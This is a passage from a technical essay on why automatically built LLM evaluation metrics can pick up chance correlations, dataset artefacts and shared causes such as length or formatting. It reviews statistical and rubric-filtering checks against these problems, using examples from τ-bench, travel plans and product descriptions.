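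where each *Z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. With 30 metrics, the largest of the 30 draws has a median size of 2.28. One time in twenty, it exceeds 3.14. Dividing by √*n* gives the following correlations for the best of 30 metrics that measure nothing (the approximation runs slightly high for the smallest samples):

| Independent observations | Typical best correlation | Exceeded one time in twenty |
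|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 57 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.4 would be impressive with 200 observations, but with only 25, the best of 30 random metrics would reach about 0.4 by chance. Fan and colleagues suggest calling a finding spurious if it is no higher than the 90th or 95th percentile of results from pure noise. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) applies the same approach to labels that are not quantities, which would include a thumbs up or down.

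### Why 200 airline conversations are not 200 observations

The airline study used 25 tasks from Sierra Research's *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Each task was run eight times, giving 200 conversations. Ryan and colleagues fitted 30 candidate metrics to these conversations: 20 single-criterion judges, eight rubric judges, one example-based judge and one prompt-optimised judge.

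Which row of the table applies? Eight conversations about the same request resemble one another, and statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*R* − 1)ρ

Here *R* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. The 200 conversations would count as 200 independent observations if ρ were 0, but only 25 if ρ were 1, because every run of a task would then end the same way.

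The published results for these airline tasks make it possible to work out ρ. They include the average success rate and the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed. A GPT-4o agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, the design Ryan and colleagues also used, succeeded 32.5% of the time, and both of two attempts succeeded 23.3% of the time. Were all tasks equally hard, the second figure would be 0.325², or 10.6%. The excess, divided by the total variance, is the intraclass correlation:

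ρ = (0.233 − 0.106) / (0.325 × 0.675) = 0.58

Across the six agents with complete results, ρ ranges from 0.36 to 0.58. With eight runs per task, the design effect is 3.5 to 5.1, so the 200 conversations carry as much information as 40 to 57 independent ones. The best of 30 noise metrics would then typically correlate at 0.30 to 0.36, twice what a team would expect if it treated all 200 as independent.

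This calculation applies in full to a metric that depends only on the task. For a correlation, the formula uses the product of the label's ρ and the metric's ρ, so the effective sample size shrinks less if the metric's scores vary between runs of the same task. With a ρ of 0.5 for the metric and 0.58 for the label, the conversations would count as about 66 independent observations. But the concern here is with metrics whose scores depend mostly on the task. The top-weighted airline metric, for example, scores how well the assistant applies membership benefits, which must depend heavily on what the customer wanted.

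Other agents also tend to get the same result when they repeat a task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports intraclass correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 0.59 to 0.95 for 16 models that each attempted 99 recent programming problems five times. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on four problems in five. Confidence intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

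The mistake can also suppress the warning that appears when *p* > 0.05, because *p* depends on *n*. The final airline score had a Kendall's tau of 0.247 with the outcomes. By the standard formula for data without ties, the threshold for *p* = 0.05 is about 0.09 with 200 independent observations, 0.22 with 40, and 0.28 with 25. A tau of 0.247 is therefore well above the threshold if *n* is 200, but would trigger the warning if *n* is 25.

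Adding new tasks is more useful than repeating runs of the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 tasks 4 times each gives the average score a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Ryan and colleagues had little room to add tasks, since the airline benchmark has only 50 and they kept half for testing.

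### What the number of negative metrics can reveal

The metrics that a filter discards can help estimate how many of the ones it keeps are noise, because noise metrics are equally likely to have positive or negative correlations. If every useful metric has a positive correlation, the negative ones are all noise, and about as many noise metrics should remain among the positives. The comparison works best between correlations of similar strength. For example, if nine of 30 candidates have correlations above 0.2 and two have correlations below −0.2, roughly two of the nine are probably noise.

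Applied to the airline run, this gives an alarming answer. Two of the top five were negative, so about two of the three survivors should be noise. But the count is far too small to support that. If the top five contained *m* noise metrics and every useful metric were positive, the probability of seeing exactly two negatives would be:

| Noise metrics in the top five | Noise metrics left after filtering | Probability of two negatives |
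|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 38% |
| 4 | 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 3 | 31% |

The result fits almost as well with none of the surviving metrics being spurious as with all of them being spurious. Counting the signs of all 30 candidates would be more informative, but Ryan and colleagues do not report the signs of the other 25.

Overlap between metrics is another problem. If ten judges score nearly the same thing, their weights will have the same sign. All ten could be positive by chance, and counting negatives would then give an estimate of zero noise. LLM judges overlap a good deal, so their signs provide much less information than the same number of independent coin flips.

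For generated metrics the count probably also comes out too low. Because the LLM draws its criteria from the same labelled outputs, a metric built on an accident of those outputs starts out with a positive correlation, and noise of this kind doesn't fall evenly on both sides. A useful metric with a reversed scale causes the opposite error, because it counts as noise when it isn't. (Knockoffs, which are artificial decoy metrics, put the same idea on a firmer footing.)

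A high share of negative weights is a reason to distrust the positive ones. A low share is only weak evidence that the positive weights aren't due to chance. It is no evidence against other sources of spurious weights, since dataset artefacts and shared causes can give many metrics positive weights.

### When more candidates make the score worse

If luck matters this much, adding weak candidates to a small dataset should do harm. Ryan and colleagues ran AutoMetrics with only the existing metrics from their bank, with only generated metrics, and with both. These are the average Kendall correlations over five runs with Qwen3-32B, measured on development data:

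| Dataset | Existing only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| Chatbot | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
| Product descriptions | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
| Code | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| Travel plans | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |

Adding the existing metrics improved results on chatbot responses and code, which have thousands of examples, but worsened them on the two smallest datasets. Results fell from 0.433 to 0.329 on travel plans, which have 37 training examples, and from 0.503 to 0.474 on product descriptions, which have 57.

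Ryan and colleagues suspect that existing metrics are noisy predictors on unfamiliar tasks and can correlate spuriously when the regression has few labels. They did not check whether the existing metrics that reached the top five were unrelated to quality. Even a metric weakly related to quality could rank above a better one by chance when there are only 37 labels.

The travel result is also less certain than its 95% confidence intervals suggest. The drop is larger than the intervals, but they reflect differences between runs, and all five runs used the same development plans. Only 35 plans were left after training for development and testing combined. On product descriptions, even the published intervals overlap.

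Two other results support this. When Ryan and colleagues varied the number of retrieved candidates, the result for travel plans was best with five candidates, at 0.385, compared with 0.371 with ten, 0.302 with 20 and 0.329 with 30. The result for code, which had far more labels, improved steadily from 0.124 to 0.152 over the same range. The first five candidates that the search retrieves are often generated metrics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of candidates. When they cut the training set for code to 10 or 20 labels, generated metrics alone again did better than the full bank.

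The sign filter could not have prevented any of this, because it exempts existing metrics. The metrics that Ryan and colleagues consider the noisiest therefore stay in the score, whatever sign they get by chance. Using only generated metrics when there are fewer than 80 labels is a cruder rule but probably a better one.

### A travel rubric built around Japan in winter

The top-weighted metric in the published travel run, at 0.1963, is a rubric for cultural and local content. A plan scores a 5 for including at least five local experiences, three specific dining options and three links. The rubric's examples of local experiences are snow monkeys and winter illuminations, and its example of a seasonal tradition is KFC for Christmas, a real custom in Japan. Failing to mention KFC at Christmas is also an example in its description of a 2.

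The LLM presumably read at least one plan for a winter trip to Japan before writing this rubric. Another line, which gives the lowest score to "luxury dining for a budget trip", seems to have a similar origin. In one of the rated examples, a person asked to visit Hong Kong and spend less money, the planner suggested Michelin-starred restaurants, and the person rated the plan 1 out of 5.

Such a rubric fits the sample partly because the plan that inspired it will score well on it and already has a good label. Among 37 training plans, a single plan two standard deviations above average on both the metric and the label adds 4/37, or 0.11, to their correlation, and so contributes to the rubric's weight.

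Another request in the same data consists of the single word "Kauai". The planner replied with a five-day itinerary on a student budget for late March. Snow monkeys and Christmas are irrelevant to a trip to Hawaii in March. A sensible LLM judge would treat the Japanese details as illustrations and look for Hawaiian equivalents, while a literal one would mark the plan down for leaving them out. The traveller rated this plan 2 out of 5, so the literal judge's low score would match the rating for the wrong reason and raise the fitted weight. With a sample this small, the regression can't distinguish between the two judges.

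The criterion itself may be sound, since travellers plausibly do want local character. The rubric's quotas and the details taken from particular trips are spurious. A planner optimised against the rubric could gain points by adding a fifth excursion and a third link whether or not anyone wants them.

The metric with the second-highest weight, 0.1927, makes the problem bigger because it nearly duplicates the rubric. It is a single-criterion judge for "authentic local traditions, cuisine, and unique regional activities". If the two judges' scores move together, a plan that is one standard deviation better on local content gains 0.389 on its predicted rating, while the same improvement in accommodation options gains 0.182. Local content accounts for 43% of the total weight, but would have accounted for 28% if only the rubric had been selected alongside the other three metrics. One-component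 PLS doesn't divide a shared contribution between near-duplicates, so generating the same idea twice roughly doubles its influence.

Artefacts can get into labels too, even ones that a computer checks. The airline outcomes come from an automatic comparison with an answer key, but Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. An assistant that does the right thing on such a task can fail, and it will tend to fail on all eight runs. Any metric that penalises the right behaviour then gains weight, and the repeated failures make the evidence look stronger than it is.

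### Length and quality with a shared cause

Collecting more labels reduces chance correlations, and a broader sample dilutes artefacts, but neither removes a correlation that comes from a shared cause. Suppose careful writers produce answers that are both better and longer, so that length and quality have a correlation of 0.4. Adding or trimming padding doesn't change an answer's quality, so length itself has no effect on quality. As the best case for the fit, suppose also that the labels measure quality perfectly.

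The metric set contains length and an LLM judge. The judge's score is quality plus a random error of equal variance, so half of the variation in its scores is noise. Its correlation with quality is √0.5, or 0.71, and its correlation with length is 0.4 × 0.71, or 0.28. The least-squares weight on length is then

*b* = (0.4 − 0.71 × 0.28) / (1 − 0.28²) = 0.20 / 0.92 = 0.22

and the judge gets 0.65. These are population values, what the fit would converge on with unlimited data. With 80 labels, the 95% confidence interval for length's weight runs from about 0.06 to 0.37. With 10,000, it runs from 0.20 to 0.23, so more data only makes the team more confident in a weight that is useless for optimisation. Non-negative least squares gives the same answer, because both weights are already positive. One-component PLS gives length even more, 0.32.

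The positive weight on length is correct. Among answers with the same judge score, longer ones are better on average because they more often come from careful writers. Length makes up for part of what the judge misses, and including it raises the explained variance from 0.50 to 0.54, a small but useful gain for predicting ratings.

If the team optimises against the score, padding an answer by a little over two standard deviations raises the score as much as improving its quality by one standard deviation, and padding is much easier.

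The size of the problem depends on how good the judge is:

| Share of the judge's variance that is noise | Weight on length |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

With a perfect judge, length would have nothing left to explain, so its weight would be zero. A better judge would therefore reduce length's weight, but averaging ten runs of the same judge would mostly not help, because LLM judges tend to repeat their errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark and found that ten ratings of the same item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If the judge in this example behaved like that, averaging ten runs would leave length with a weight of 0.16 to 0.21, compared with 0.04 if its errors were independent.

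Length is the easiest spurious metric to compute. Formatting, confident tone and the number of links can also get positive weights whenever the people or models that produce better work tend to format more, sound more confident or include more links.

### Superficial cues inside the judges

Leaving length out of the metric set keeps it out of the score only if the other metrics ignore length too. Even before LLM judges became common, researchers found that learned metrics relied on such cues. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human scores in the evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. In their example, a grammar checker would look like an excellent measure of dialogue quality on a dialogue dataset that contains only professional writing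 and ungrammatical nonsense.

Their main case was faithfulness, meaning whether a summary contains only what the article supports. Using human ratings of 16 summarisation systems, they compared two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, with density, a trivial measure of the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copying is a safe way to be faithful, but density cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. It still matched DAE and beat FactCC. The two trained metrics also correlated more strongly with density (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with the human ratings (0.36 and 0.38).

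The damage appeared when Durmus and colleagues used the metrics to decide which of two systems was more faithful:

| Metric | Correct, all pairs of systems | Correct, faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

All three metrics look good over all pairs, but they did worse than a coin flip among the best systems of the day, which reworded the article and stayed faithful to it. A developer with one of these systems would have used the metric where it failed. When Durmus and colleagues trained a metric to make density hard to recover from its internal representation, its accuracy rose to 59.2% on these systems and to 85.3% over all pairs.

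In dialogue, they found that a combination of length and perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text) beat every trained metric on one of three datasets. Those trained metrics are now mostly of historical interest, but the same cues still affect newer ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three LLM judges in 2025. They had a language model rewrite each response to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Because rewriting also changes other things, they rewrote the result again to remove the feature and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. LLM judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Averaged over the five features,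 having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference. A team that used this reward model as a metric would optimise for features that people on the whole slightly disliked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, human raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers contain more technical terms. Although this association is weak, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the controlled pairs for jargon. List formatting can also look superficial, but people still tended to like it when structure alone varied. The reward models, trained on data in which raters had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time, were therefore wrong about it in only about 15% of cases.

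This evidence matters for AutoMetrics because nearly all the existing metrics it recommends are reward models. One of them, GRM, has the highest weight in the published code run and the third-highest in the chatbot run. Its developers trained it on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data, the same collection used to train all four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. They did not test GRM, so it may be free of the problem, but its positive weight is not evidence of that.

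The cues also differ from one judge to the next. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In a separate test, one answer was a padded version of the other. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so 0 means no preference:

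| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

To check whether markdown really is easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, which shows they could also tell padding from substance.

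All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer ones, but the finding that preferences vary between models is more likely to hold. Swapping Llama for Claude as the judge, with the same prompt, would change a preference for padding into a mild preference for brevity, and the metric would quite possibly keep the same positive weight. Length-controlled scoring would remove the length preference but not the larger preference for formatting.

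In the product-description run, formatting compliance already has the highest weight, and all five metrics are LLM judges. If the other four favour markdown anywhere near as much as most of Soumik's judges did, the composite score rewards formatting through its own metric and again through up to four metrics meant to measure other things.

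## Adding stronger automatic checks

A sign filter uses one bit of information per metric, so its failures are weak evidence of what automation could do. Much stronger checks exist, and most need no new labels.

### Holding out whole tasks or sources

Ordinary cross-validation fits the weights on most of the labelled outputs and tests them on the rest. This test is far too easy to pass when the outputs include repeated runs of the same tasks. If a team randomly picks 160 of the 200 airline conversations for fitting, almost all of the other 40 will come from tasks that also appear in the 160. A metric that only separates easy tasks from hard ones will then predict the held-out outcomes about as well as the ones used for fitting.

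The remedy is to hold out five whole tasks at a time, fit on the other 20, and repeat until all 25 have been held out. The LLM has to propose its criteria from scratch in each round, because criteria written after reading the held-out conversations contain information from them.

The same applies to sources. A metric that detects "Order now" gives the same value for every output from a given version of the product writer, so it predicts nothing when a team fits on one version and tests on the other.

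This check catches artefacts confined to some tasks or sources, but misses a pattern that runs through all of them, such as careful writers producing longer answers everywhere. It also requires a record of the division, such as which version wrote which description, because without one there is nothing to hold out.

### Ruling out luck among many candidates

A permutation test estimates how strongly the best of the 30 metrics would correlate with the labels by chance. The team shuffles the labels among the outputs, computes all 30 correlations and records the largest absolute value. After 1,000 shuffles, it keeps only the metrics whose real correlation exceeds 95% of those maxima. This threshold accounts for both the number of metrics and their overlap, since 30 near-copies of one judge produce a lower maximum than 30 unrelated metrics.

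The shuffling has to keep the eight outcomes of each airline task together. For metrics that depend only on the task, this raises the threshold from about 0.22 to about 0.5.

A team that insisted on such a high threshold would lose most of its modestly useful metrics. With the 57 training labels for product descriptions, the threshold would be about 0.42, and a metric with a true correlation of 0.3 would pass roughly one time in six.

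Stability selection checks whether a metric keeps being chosen when the data change. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running the selection method on many random subsamples and keeping the variables it picks most often. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), they recommend 100 subsamples, each usually half the data, and a threshold between 60% and 90%. If the method picks *q* of *p* candidates each time and the threshold is π, the expected number of noise metrics that get through is at most

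*q*² / ((2π − 1)*p*)

For AutoMetrics, which picks five of 30, the bound on bad metrics is 1.0 at a threshold of 90% and 4.2 at 60%. A guarantee of at most four bad metrics in a set of about five is of little use, so a team would want the 90% threshold. In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) draw the subsamples in pairs that share no observations, so the same bound holds for any number of pairs.

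The method is good at removing metrics that depend on one or two outputs, because each output is missing from half of the subsamples. If the snow-monkey rubric gets some of its weight from a single travel plan, for example, it would lose that weight in half of the runs. Luck spread over many outputs is harder to remove, because all the subsamples come from the same lucky sample. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that success depends on the quality of the rankings the method assigns.

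To use knockoffs, the team generates a decoy for each metric, with the same distribution and the same correlations with the other metrics, without using the labels. It then fits all 60 together and subtracts the absolute weight of each decoy from that of the original. For a metric that adds nothing to the others, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the negative differences, like the count of negative weights, give an estimate of how many of the positive ones are noise. The team keeps metrics whose difference is at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest value for which

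(1 + number of differences at or below −*t*) / (number at or above *t*)

is no more than the share of false discoveries it will accept.

The 1 in the numerator matters a lot for small metric sets. With a 10% limit on false discoveries, the procedure must select at least ten metrics or none. Selecting five requires a limit of at least 20%, even if no decoy wins by as much as *t*. Building good decoys requires knowing how the metrics vary together, but a team can learn this by scoring thousands of unlabelled outputs.

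These guarantees all assume that the candidate metrics were fixed before anyone looked at the labels. AutoMetrics breaks this assumption because it draws its criteria from the labelled outputs, so some noise metrics will match the real labels better than their decoys do, and better than they match shuffled labels. A team can fix this by generating criteria from half of the labels and testing them on the other half, but with 37 travel plans that leaves fewer than 20 for each step.

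Even with unlimited labels, these methods establish only that an association is real, so "Order now" and length would both pass.

### Removing near-duplicates

The standard check for redundancy regresses each metric on all the others and computes its variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − *R*²). For the clarity and readability judges, whose correlation was 0.8, the factor is 2.8. The usual cut-offs are 5 and 10, so both judges would pass the check, even though their overlap turned readability's weight negative. A limit on pairwise correlations of, say, 0.7 would flag the pair.

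When two metrics are highly correlated, someone has to choose which to keep. In software engineering, where researchers predict buggy modules from metrics such as lines of code, domain experts have often made that choice. *AutoSpearman* (Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Treude, 2018) automates it. From each group of highly correlated metrics, the method keeps the one least correlated with the metrics outside the group. It also checks variance inflation. The method doesn't use the outcome labels, so it cannot overfit to them.

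One study compared AutoSpearman with nine common selection methods on 13 datasets, each with 885 to 23,014 modules and at most 32 metrics. Across new training samples from the same dataset, the common methods consistently selected only 6% to 41% of the metrics. AutoSpearman consistently selected a median of 69%, but it reduced predictive performance by one or two percentage points. If selection varies this much on datasets of that size, a team with 80 labels and 30 candidate metrics should expect its top five to change from one sample to the next.

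A redundancy check would probably have removed one of the two local-content judges from the travel score, which would have stopped the double counting. But it doesn't catch spurious metrics such as a random number, which passes because it correlates with nothing. The rule for choosing within a group can even favour noise, because the more erratic of two clarity judges will correlate less with the outside metrics and so be kept.

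### Comparing users and settings

Invariant prediction is the one purely statistical check here that can sometimes expose a shared cause. The team divides its labelled outputs by setting, such as budget and business travellers, or two versions of the assistant. For every subset of the metrics, it tests whether the relationship between those metrics and the labels is the same in each setting. It then keeps the metrics that appear in every subset that passes. Five metrics have 32 subsets and 30 have over a billion, so in practice the team runs this check after selecting its metrics.

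In the example of careful writers, length had a weight of 0.22 alongside an imperfect judge. Suppose a second group of writers is paid by the word, so that length is unrelated to care. Its weight in that group is zero, and the difference between the groups shows that length doesn't itself improve quality. But detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time takes about 165 labels in each group. And if careful writers write more in both groups, the weight is 0.22 in both, so length passes the check even though it doesn't improve quality.

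The method comes with a proof that the surviving metrics directly affect the labels, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%. The proof assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the metrics and the labels. Shared causes are usually unmeasured, so the guarantee is weakest where a team most needs it. The guarantee also applies only to the labels, not to the target. If hurried raters reward fluent nonsense in every setting, the method will correctly keep fluency, because fluency does affect their labels.

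The check can also flag a sound metric as unstable. For example, a sound price metric may look unstable because budget travellers care about price and business travellers don't. Software can report the difference, but judging whether the two groups should differ requires knowledge of travellers.

### Damaging outputs on purpose

Perturbation tests edit an output and look at what happens to its score. Ryan and colleagues used two such tests:

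sensitivity = share of outputs whose damaged version scores lower than the original

stability = 1 − average absolute difference between the scores of the original and a rewrite of equal quality

A metric that assigns random scores has a sensitivity of about 50%. One that gives everything the same score has perfect stability but zero sensitivity, so neither stability nor sensitivity is very informative on its own.

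To damage outputs, an LLM reads the task and some examples and proposes one to three general strategies for making outputs worse on a stated dimension. It then applies each strategy subtly or obviously. It creates the rewrites of equal quality by rephrasing, reordering or swapping in synonyms. The AutoMetrics composite scores fell after damage in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases on simplification, chatbot responses and travel plans.

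The colleague who checked the simplification edits saw 30 original pairs, 30 rewrites of equal quality and 90 damaged versions. Their ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a stability of 0.80. So about one damaged sentence in six did not look worse to the reader, either because the edit failed or because the reader missed the damage. With 90 damaged sentences, the margin of error is at least eight points either way, and there was only one reader. The check supports the claim that most of the edits worked as intended, but it did not cover kinds of damage that the LLM did not generate.

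That gap matters for one of the product-description metrics, avoidance of the product's weaknesses. The metric's definition says that good examples omit drawbacks, while bad ones mention flaws such as "may clog pores". Ryan and colleagues did not run the perturbation tests on this task, but the metric could plausibly pass them. An LLM asked to make a description worse may well insert a drawback, which would lower the score and count as a success.

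The edit that would expose the problem is deleting a true warning that some buyers need. The metric would go up, and a buyer with acne would call the description worse. An LLM that regards drawbacks as flaws is unlikely to list their removal as a way of doing damage, particularly if a similar model wrote the metric in the first place. (Whether a shop wants such warnings in its copy is for the shop to decide, although the copywriting brief in this dataset did ask for no overpromising.)

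Sensitivity shows that bad edits lower the score, but optimisation depends on whether edits that raise the score are good, and a metric can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Because Ryan and colleagues tested whole composite scores, they could have missed one bad metric among four sound ones. Testing each metric separately would take little extra work, since the edited outputs already exist.

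### Filters for LLM-written rubrics

In 2026 several groups built filters for rubrics made of many yes-or-no criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). An LLM reads a prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria. If more than two responses satisfy a criterion, it is too coarse to separate them, and the LLM splits it into finer ones. RRD discards a new criterion as redundant if an LLM finds it overlaps with existing ones, and as misaligned if it favours a response from Llama3-8B over one from the much stronger GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejections and, on average, expands about seven criteria to about 20.

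RRD then sets the weights to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a column of ones. This reduces the weight of correlated criteria and needs no labels. For example, if two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is unrelated to both (all with equal variance), the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. Two perfect duplicates would get 0.71 each, or 1.41 together, so including the same criterion twice still raises its total weight by 41%, compared with 100% under equal weights.

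These are the percentages of pairs in which GPT-4o, as the judge, picked the right response:

| Method | JudgeBench | Human preferences (PPE) |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Rubric written after seeing responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

JudgeBench here consists of 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Most of the improvement over the naive rubric on this set comes from letting the LLM see some responses first. RRD itself contributes more on the 10,200 human preferences, where it adds nine points to a rubric that had performed slightly worse than using no rubric. No experiment removes only the misalignment filter, so its share of the gain is unknown.

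Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, filtered on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, for which GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 criteria. Sixteen models answered, and three LLM judges marked every answer. Five filters then removed:

- criteria that every model passed;
- criteria that every model failed;
- misaligned criteria, which the two top-scoring models failed and the bottom one passed;
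- criteria whose verdict changed when the same judge repeated its marking;
- questions with no criteria left.

Together, the filters removed 4,512 criteria, or 34.9%. Before filtering, the judges agreed on the rank of at least 14 of the 16 models. Afterwards they agreed on all 16, and the average gap between neighbouring models grew by 47%.

The gap between models widened mostly because removing criteria shrank the denominator. A criterion that all the models pass adds nothing to the differences between them but still counts in the denominator. If the removed criteria had contributed no differences at all, reducing the denominator from 12,920 to 8,408 would have widened the gaps by 54%. The 47% increase is therefore not evidence that the remaining criteria measure quality better. Agreement among three LLM judges also does not show that they agree with people, and Malaquias Junior and colleagues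 leave that comparison to future work.

In RRD, a "misaligned" criterion is one that conflicts with the assumption that GPT-4o's response is better than Llama3-8B's, not necessarily with what people want. The assumption usually holds, but Shen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, calibrated uncertainty or a refusal. They recommend turning the filter off in such domains, checking against several strong models, or exempting the criteria that are prone to reversal, which requires someone to know which criteria those are.

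Prosa's version is more circular, because the reference ranking comes from the same criteria and judges that the filter is meant to clean. If most of the criteria favour thoroughness, models that write long answers rank highest. A criterion such as "adds nothing the user did not ask for" may then fail the top two models and pass the lowest-ranked one, which writes short answers, so the filter deletes it. The ranking becomes more uniform but also more biased. Criteria that share the bias agree with the ranking, so the filter never removes them.

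Prosa's rubric may favor GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, which finished first and second. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria with three reference answers in view, one of them its own. The two may instead simply be the best models, and the study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

The filter is also weak against noise. A metric that measures an irrelevant property that each model has with probability one half will show the forbidden pattern, and so be removed, only one time in eight. Even a sign filter removes half of such metrics.

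*Rubricon* (October 2026) filters by content instead of by ranking. It instructs an LLM to add missing criteria if they refer to something concrete, such as a fact, a threshold or a safety issue, and to skip any that are vague, redundant or purely stylistic. A rule like this would exclude many formatting criteria without needing any data, but it would also exclude sound ones in copywriting, where style is part of the job.

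Even with these checks, human-written rubrics are still needed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey from June 2026, reports an experiment on 1,147 hard comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the accuracy of judgements by 27% on average. It also reports that LLM-written rubrics are consistent within one model but diverge between models. Checking a rubric with the model that wrote it is therefore likely to produce agreement even if the rubric is poor.

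### Weighting criteria by importance

Suppose a rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" has three criteria: the answer is correct, has a heading, and closes in a friendly way. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than "Paris" alone. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Not All Criteria Matter* to argue for weighting criteria by importance.

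The method asks an LLM to compare the criteria two at a time, in both orders, and say which matters more. If the two verdicts agree, the winner counts as α times as important as the loser. Otherwise, the criteria count as equal. The weights are the principal eigenvector of the resulting table of ratios. If the verdicts are too inconsistent across pairs, the LLM compares the pairs again. In the example, with α = 3 and the two minor criteria tied, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and "Paris" wins. With α = 2, the weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the result would be a draw.

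On six benchmarks, this method beat equal weights by 1.64% to 5.79% in relative terms. The largest gain was from 72.0% to 76.2% correct. It also beat RRD's correlation-aware weights on all six, by about one percentage point on average. Yang and colleagues chose α and the tolerance for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may make the method look slightly better than it is, though the results barely changed with α when it was at least 2.

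The method derives the weights from the wording of the prompt and criteria, without using labels or outputs, so chance correlations can't affect them. For the same reason, it cannot detect when a judge called "clarity" responds to markdown instead. Every weight in the eigenvector is positive, so the method removes no criteria. It reduces the influence of trivial criteria but increases the influence of spurious ones that sound important. Yang and colleagues also warn that in specialised fields such as healthcare, the LLM may lack the knowledge to identify which criteria matter, and they suggest adding expert comparisons.

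### What is left for people

With a few dozen labels, a team can run grouped validation, a redundancy check and perturbation tests on each metric. Permutation tests, stability selection and knockoffs become much more useful with several hundred independent examples. The table lists what each check can do about a metric whose weight comes from chance, a dataset artefact or a shared cause.

| Check | Chance | Dataset artefact | Shared cause | Left for human judgement |
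|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding out tasks or sources | Partly | If confined to some groups | No | Which divisions matter |
| Permutation test | Yes | No | No | Whether a real association reflects quality |
| Stability selection | Partly | If it rests on a few outputs | No | The same |
| Knockoffs | Yes, with enough labels | No | No | The same |
| Redundancy check | No | No | No | Which duplicate to keep |
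| Invariant prediction | Partly | If it differs between settings | If its strength differs between settings | Whether the groups should differ |
| Perturbation tests | If the metric ignores damage | If someone thinks of the right edit | If someone thinks of the right edit | Which edits make an output worse |
| RRD and Prosa misalignment filters | A small share | If it contradicts the reference ranking | If it contradicts the reference ranking | Whether the reference ranking is right |
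| Importance weights | No | Less weight if the criterion looks minor | Less weight if the criterion looks minor | What matters in a specialised field |

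## What domain experts add and where they go wrong

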